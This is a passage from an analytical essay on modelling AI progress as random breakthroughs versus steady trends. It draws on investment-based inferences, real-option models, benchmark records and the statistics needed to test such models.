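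The spending formula can also include the risk of disaster. If there is a 20% chance that the breakthrough destroys the prize, the expected prize falls from $1 trillion to $800 billion, and the lone laboratory's best budget falls from $17 billion to $12 billion. This calculation counts only the laboratory's own loss. If the disaster also harmed people outside the laboratory, the best budget from their point of view would be lower, and could be zero.

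### Working backwards from spending to beliefs

If firms choose their budgets sensibly, an outsider should be able to run the calculation in reverse and infer what they expect. The formula alone cannot do this, because it links the prize to the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a single investor spent $755 billion a year on research, the 2026 forecast for capital spending by the five largest builders of AI infrastructure. At α = 0.5 and δ = 10%, that budget would be right for any of these beliefs:

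| Breakthrough rate at $1 billion a year | Implied prize | Implied mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $63 trillion | 36 years |
| 1% | $13 trillion | 3.6 years |
| 10% | $8 trillion | 4 months |

A large budget can therefore mean that investors expect a breakthrough very soon, or that they expect a distant one to be enormously valuable.

Wachter and Wachter instead use the same firms' spending to infer how much more productive AI must have become for the investment to break even. The five firms invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and this investment just replaced it, the firms owned $620 billion of capital. Actual and projected investment for 2024–2027 comes to $2,452 billion, enough to raise the capital stock about 2.7-fold and keep replacing what wears out. In the model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity,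 so productivity must also have jumped by a factor of about 2.7 for the investment to break even.

That jump has already happened in the model, before the spending it explains. Wachter and Wachter then allow for another jump of the same size in 2029 and in 2030, each with a 50% chance. They chose 50% because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that probability, rather than inferring it from investment. This gives a 25% chance of no further jump, a 50% chance of one, and a 25% chance of two. Two further jumps would multiply productivity by another 7.2.

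For later years, they use the stock market to estimate the yearly chance of a jump. The dividend yield of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was about 1% in May 2026. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A jump by a factor of 2.7 adds 170%, so a yearly chance of about 4% produces average growth of 7%. This calculation attributes all the expected growth to AI jumps. If dividends would grow by 2% a year without them, the chance would be about 3%.

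In the model, the chance of a breakthrough drives the spending of hundreds of billions a year. The yearly chance rises to 50% in 2028 even if firms invest nothing. When it does, the capital worth owning rises from about $1.7 trillion to $3 trillion before any new breakthrough has occurred, because firms want capacity ready in case one comes.

The chance of a breakthrough later falls from 50% a year to 4%, which is a 17-fold drop in the breakthrough rate. If spending set the rate with α = 0.5, firms would have to cut their research budgets almost 300-fold to cause that drop. But in Wachter and Wachter's scenario with no further jumps, the firms still invest about $440 billion in 2031, so the paper's results contain no estimate of α. In reality, the same computers can serve customers and run experiments, so investment probably affects the chance of a breakthrough as well as responding to it.

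The estimated jump of 2.7 is also uncertain. Wachter and Wachter warn that the investment could be a bubble, in which case it reflects a mistaken belief. Firms in a winner-take-all race may also build more in total than the market can use. If each firm expected to be the sole survivor, the implied jump would range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The investment figures also include ordinary warehouses and offices, which bias the estimate downward. If these took $100 billion a year throughout, the same formula would give a jump of 5.8. The 2.7 would be too high if some of the spending was early building for the jumps of 2029 and 2030 rather than a response to a past jump.

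### Investment in AGI as an option

Gries and Naudé had earlier treated AGI research as a real option, which is a right to invest later if conditions become favourable. In their model, the firm's prospective profit jumps up with breakthroughs and down with backlashes. As in Wachter and Wachter's model, spending does not affect how often the jumps arrive. The firm pays a constant amount per year for research and chooses only when to stop and launch what it has.

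A firm that delays its launch may get a better system or a more favorable market. It launches when its prospective profit first reaches a threshold, which rises with the total spent so far, including interest. At $10 billion a year and 5% interest, that total is $130 billion after ten years and $344 billion after twenty, so launching after twenty years requires about 2.6 times as much prospective profit as launching after ten.

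If the average jump is upwards, the expected time to launch is finite. More frequent jumps can shorten or lengthen this time, depending on how breakthroughs compare with backlashes and on how much the jumps add to the value of waiting. Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI research will probably take too long and cost too much for most private firms. That would leave governments and a few very large companies, such as Google or Alibaba.

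They put no numbers on the time or the cost, so this conclusion is a judgement, not a calculation. The threshold is also questionable because it depends on how much the firm has already spent on research. Waiting cannot recover that money, so it should not affect the decision to launch. A firm that ignored it would launch sooner than the model predicts, especially after a long search.

A real laboratory can hold back a working system in the hope of a better one. The option model includes this choice, but the spending formula leaves it out and assumes that the investor collects a fixed prize on the day of the breakthrough. If the laboratory can wait, a larger research budget would bring forward the discovery but not necessarily the launch.

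## Does AI progress arrive in random jumps, and could the model be tested?

The most serious objection to a model of random breakthroughs is that broad measures of AI progress hardly jump. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record scores on its Capabilities Index since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. By June 2026 the record had risen from 137 to 162, or about 14 points a year. All 13 record-setting models scored within 2.2 points of the line.

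The line has also predicted well since then. It predicted a score of 165 for 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with a 90% range of 162 to 171 for the next record. Epoch later scored Astra at 167. Such a forecast would not be possible if progress depended on memoryless breakthroughs.

METR's time horizons also rise fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale. The horizon at 50% reliability was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably. METR's figures from January 2026 imply that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, however, a correction lowered recent values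 by up to 20%.

Neither measure could rule out small jumps. The 90% interval for the score of Claude Fable 5, which held the index record in June, runs from 159 to 166, a range equal to about half a year of progress. The index also averages over many benchmarks that improve at different times, so a jump on one of them may barely affect the index.

The index sped up once. Records by models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year, less than half the later pace. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 instead, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that METR's trend accelerated by 40% in October 2024. If reasoning was a breakthrough, it mainly made these measures rise faster.

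### How random advances can produce a smooth curve

Random advances can produce a smooth curve if they are small and frequent. Suppose equal-sized advances arrive as a Poisson process and raise the index by 14 points a year on average. If each adds s points, there are 14/s advances in an average year, and the standard deviation of the yearly gain is √(14s).

| Points per advance | Advances per year | Standard deviation of the yearly gain | Chance of six months with no advance |
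|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 140 | 1.2 points | almost none |
| 1 | 14 | 3.7 points | 0.1% |
| 7 | 2 | 9.9 points | 37% |
| 14 | 1 | 14 points | 61% |

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their model of self-improving AI. As each idea gets smaller, the random time needed to reach any given capability converges to the time predicted by the smooth equation.

The scatter around Epoch's line gives a rough idea of how large the advances could be. If luck caused all of it, advances of about one point each, arriving about 14 times a year, would explain it. Measurement error must cause some of the scatter, so the typical advance is probably smaller. But the record is the best result from several laboratories, so a run of bad luck at one laboratory doesn't show if a rival does well. Progress inside a single laboratory may therefore be more uneven than the record.

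If progress consists of many small advances, its average pace is still proportional to I^α, so the spending exponent still matters. But the exponential formula for a single wait no longer describes how long a large gain takes. With one-point advances, a ten-point gain takes 8.6 months on average, with a 0.5% chance of taking more than twice as long. If the same gain came in a single random jump, that chance would be 13.5%.

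A model of one large jump could still describe an event that changes the index's slope, as reasoning models apparently did. The index shows one clear change of slope in about three and a half years, which is too little data to estimate how often such changes happen. The 95% interval for their rate runs from less than 0.01 to about 1.6 changes a year.

### Abrupt gains on single benchmarks

Progress on individual tests can look very different. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

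Even this rise doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. When the tasks in a test are about equally hard, a steadily improving system fails nearly all of them for a long time, then quickly comes to pass most of them. A better measure of its progress is the odds, the number of tasks solved for each one failed. On ARC-AGI-3, the odds rose about 330-fold between March and September. If they had grown by a constant percentage every day, the score on 24 July would have been about 30%, which is what Claude Opus 5 scored that day. Three scores from two companies are consistent with steady growth but can't prove it.

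The software around a model can also cause an apparent jump. Astra's 62.7% comes from the set-up ARC Prize uses to compare different companies' models. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own method of managing its working memory.

Scores on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose almost as abruptly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the hardest problems in early 2026. GPT-5.5 later solved about 75% and Claude Fable 5 solved 88%.

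The same new models made much smaller gains elsewhere. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 5 had its widest lead on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. On an index of nine evaluations, though, it beat Claude Fable 5 by only 61 points to 60.

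A forecaster could define a breakthrough as the first score above 50% on ARC-AGI-3. That event has a clear date, but the wait for it was not memoryless. A memoryless wait suits an event that comes without warning, and anyone who saw the 30% score in July had good reason to expect 50% soon.

### How often do technologies jump?

Older technologies offer another way to judge how likely a large jump is. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same gain. Computer chess, for example, jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007. AI Impacts found that jumps of more than about ten years were rare. It had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases.

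By this measure, the first reasoning models were a small jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about four points above the trend line for models without reasoning, or seven to eight months of progress at the older pace. The measure is of little use for ARC-AGI-3, because the test was too new to have an earlier trend.

Five verified cases do not give a probability, because nobody knows how many advances AI Impacts would have had to check to find every such case. The count also leaves out cases where a measure first rises from zero. For instance, the first working example of any technology is an infinitely large jump in the number of examples.

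AI Impacts also considered reasons why AGI might be an exception:

- **Intelligence might depend on one simple idea.** Finding it could then produce a huge gain at once. But people have discovered many other simple ideas, and large jumps are still rare.
- **A finished AI system is easy to copy.** Millions of copies could start work soon after the first. But the same is true of other software, and new programs usually replace slightly worse ones that people have already copied widely.
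- **AI could improve itself.** Each step would be only a little faster than the last, so this would not strictly be a jump, though it might look like one. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and rarely become strong enough to dominate everything else.

AI Impacts found none of these arguments convincing but considered the question open. The assessment predates modern language models, and there is now much more evidence about feedback, as described earlier. But AI Impacts' reply to the argument about copying still holds. A system that companies can copy a million times causes a sudden change only if it is already much better than the systems it replaces.

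### A test on record dates

The dates of new records allow a simple test of memorylessness. If the gaps between records are memoryless, their standard deviation equals their mean, so dividing the first by the second should give a value close to 1. The value would be 0 if records came at perfectly regular intervals.

In Epoch AI's table, new models set overall records on 17 different dates from 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026. The 16 gaps between those dates range from 16 to 104 days and average 52. Their standard deviation is 25 days, or 0.48 times the average. If records arrived at random and at a constant rate, gaps this even would occur only about once in a thousand tries.

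The result changes with the choice of dates and records:

| Records included | Gaps | Mean gap | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records from February 2024, with Epoch's dates | 16 | 52 days | 0.48 |
| The same, with Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March 2025 instead of 31 March | 16 | 52 days | 0.45 |
| Only records at least 1 point above the last one counted | 13 | 60 days | 0.58 |
| Only records at least 2 points above the last one counted | 9 | 87 days | 0.39 |
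| All records from GPT-4 in March 2023 | 17 | 70 days | 1.10 |

The last row adds one gap, the 352 days for which GPT-4 held the record, and this reverses the result. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no later model has led for as long. The resulting spread of 1.10 looks memoryless, but it could also come from mixing a slow period with a faster one, if records were rarer in 2023 because fewer companies could compete with OpenAI.

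Companies' release schedules are an even bigger problem. OpenAI made 12 of the 17 record-setting models, so the test mostly measures how regularly one company launches products. If its researchers made advances at random times but it released a new model about every seven weeks, the records would look regular even though the advances were not. Schedules also change for commercial reasons. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Google as speeding up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon, a model only slightly more capable than the one before.

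Several of the records were set by margins too small to be reliable. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but the 90% interval for its score is 3.6 points wide. A different choice of benchmarks could easily remove that record or create another.

Measuring the time taken to gain a fixed number of points avoids some of these problems. The record passed 130 in June 2024, and the next six five-point gains took 84, 96, 120, 113, 126 and 133 days. The standard deviation of these times is only 17% of their mean. If each gain had come from one memoryless jump, times this even would occur about once in 4,000 tries. This is good evidence against large random jumps in the index, but the small advances behind each release could still arrive at random.

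### How little a few breakthroughs can settle

A forecaster applying the model to rarer, larger breakthroughs has far fewer dates to work with. In the exponential model, 95% of waits fall between 0.025 and 3.69 times the mean. If only one breakthrough has occurred, after a wait of T, the 95% interval for the mean wait therefore runs from T/3.69 to T/0.025, or from 0.27T to 39T. For a laboratory that succeeded after five years, that interval is 16 months to almost 200 years.

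The interval narrows slowly as more waits become available:

| Waits observed | 95% interval for the true mean, as a multiple of the observed mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 4 | 0.46 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.59 to 2.1 |
| 16 | 0.65 to 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.83 to 1.23 |

Finding out whether spending changes the rate takes even more data. Suppose a researcher compares equal numbers of breakthroughs before and after the budget is multiplied by m. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each period is about

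n = 15.7/(α ln m)².

| α | Rise in the rate when the budget doubles | Breakthroughs needed before and after | Number needed for a tenfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | 363 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 131 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 67 | 6 |
| 1 | 100% | 33 | 3 |

At the recent average of one record every 52 days, collecting 131 records before research spending doubles would take more than 18 years. Collecting another 131 after it doubles would take about 13 years if α = 0.5. Research difficulty and the quality of AI tools would have to stay constant throughout. If the gaps between records stayed as regular as they have been since 2024, about 30 records in each period would be enough, but the test would then partly measure release schedules.

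The existing records constrain α only weakly. The first eight gaps after February 2024 add up to 467 days and the last eight to 364, so records came 28% faster in the second period. In Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest builders of AI infrastructure spent money almost twice as fast in the second period as in the first. These two changes imply an α of 0.37, but the 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 1.9 if the gaps are memoryless, and from about −0.3 to 1.1 if we allow for their regularity.

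The estimate of α also depends on whether we count records or index points. Records came more often in the second period, but each added less, so the index rose by 15.0 points a year, down from 16.4 in the first. Estimating α from points gained per year would therefore give a slightly negative value. Harder problems, or a scale on which later points are harder to gain, could have hidden the benefit of more spending, which probably did not slow research down.

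A test for acceleration has a similar difficulty. The 130 ideas in the earlier example by Li and colleagues come from a different calculation, so the near match with 131 is a coincidence. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that an observer who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas as one who did. If the feedback could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough.

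Ideas are hard to count. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting breakthroughs could record 722, 719, 372, one or none.

Laboratories could provide better data by deciding in advance what counts as a breakthrough and recording the date when their researchers first confirm each one. Release schedules would then no longer affect the dates. The table also shows that a few very large differences in budget are far more informative than many small ones. At α = 0.5, a tenfold difference requires about a tenth as many breakthroughs as a twofold one.

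### Models that leave luck out

The main alternative is to treat AI progress as continuous and calculate it from computing power and research. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) does this for the whole economy. A planner divides output between consumption and investment, and some investment goes into chips, data centres and research. This spending raises effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. More effective compute lets AI systems do more kinds of work, which raises output and pays for further investment.

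In *GATE*, unlike in the single-prize models, AI systems that can do only some of the work still earn money. This is closer to how AI companies have grown, and it makes *GATE* better for studying how spending responds to progress.

The basic version has no randomness, and its planner has perfect foresight. In an optional extension, investors are unsure how much effective compute it takes to automate work, and they revise their beliefs as they see results. This resembles the earlier case of a breakthrough of unknown difficulty. Epoch expects such uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. The model also leaves out data shortages, treats all software progress as a single number and assumes a fixed set of tasks, so it can't represent a new method that helps with only some kinds of work.

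The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the trend in METR's time horizons and adjusts it for changes in compute, the number of researchers and the help they get from AI. In the model, AI systems first take over all coding, then match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improve themselves without human help. The forecasters run the model many times with different inputs, so the range of dates comes from uncertainty about those inputs, not from random breakthroughs.

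An advantage of this approach is that every new AI system provides evidence. If time horizons fall behind the forecast, the forecasters can change their inputs within months, whereas someone waiting for a single memoryless breakthrough learns only that it hasn't happened yet. But METR's tasks are already too short for the best systems, which makes the trend harder to check.

The forecasts are imprecise even though the model leaves out luck. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project adjusted the model's output by judgement and put the median date for full coding automation in mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it comes after 2085, about 59 years after the forecast. A memoryless wait with the same median would have a 10% chance of lasting more than 22 years. The forecast is closer to the earlier example with an unknown rate and k = 1, which would give a 10% chance of waiting more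 than about 59 years.

Mistakes in the equations can also matter as much as luck. With median inputs, the previous version of the model predicted an AI system far better at coding than people in January 2027, while the new one predicts it in December 2031. About two years of this five-year difference come from the new version's weaker effect of AI on research before that point, partly because the old version did not properly account for diminishing returns. A model with random breakthroughs would have the same weakness if its α or β were wrong.

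Continuous models are better for forecasting when a broad measure will reach some level, or how a long slowdown in compute would affect it. *GATE* is better for questions about investment and the economy, and the AI Futures model for questions about automated research. The random model is more useful for a rare discovery that comes with little warning. It gives the chance that the discovery happens before a deadline, that a particular laboratory makes it first, or that the wait is very long.

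A forecaster can also combine a steady trend with random breakthroughs. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asks whether new paradigms, meaning fundamentally different ways of building AI, should have a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend. Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year, and a new method that would double this pace has a breakthrough rate of 20% a year. Without the method, a gain of 28 points takes two years. The method has a 33% chance of arriving within those two years, which reduces the expected time to 1.8 years.

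If a funder doubled the budget for finding the method and α were 0.5, the breakthrough rate would rise to 28% a year, but the average time to gain 28 points would fall by only about three weeks. If the funder instead doubled the budget for ordinary research and this raised the normal pace by 41%, the same gain would come about seven months sooner, even without a new method.
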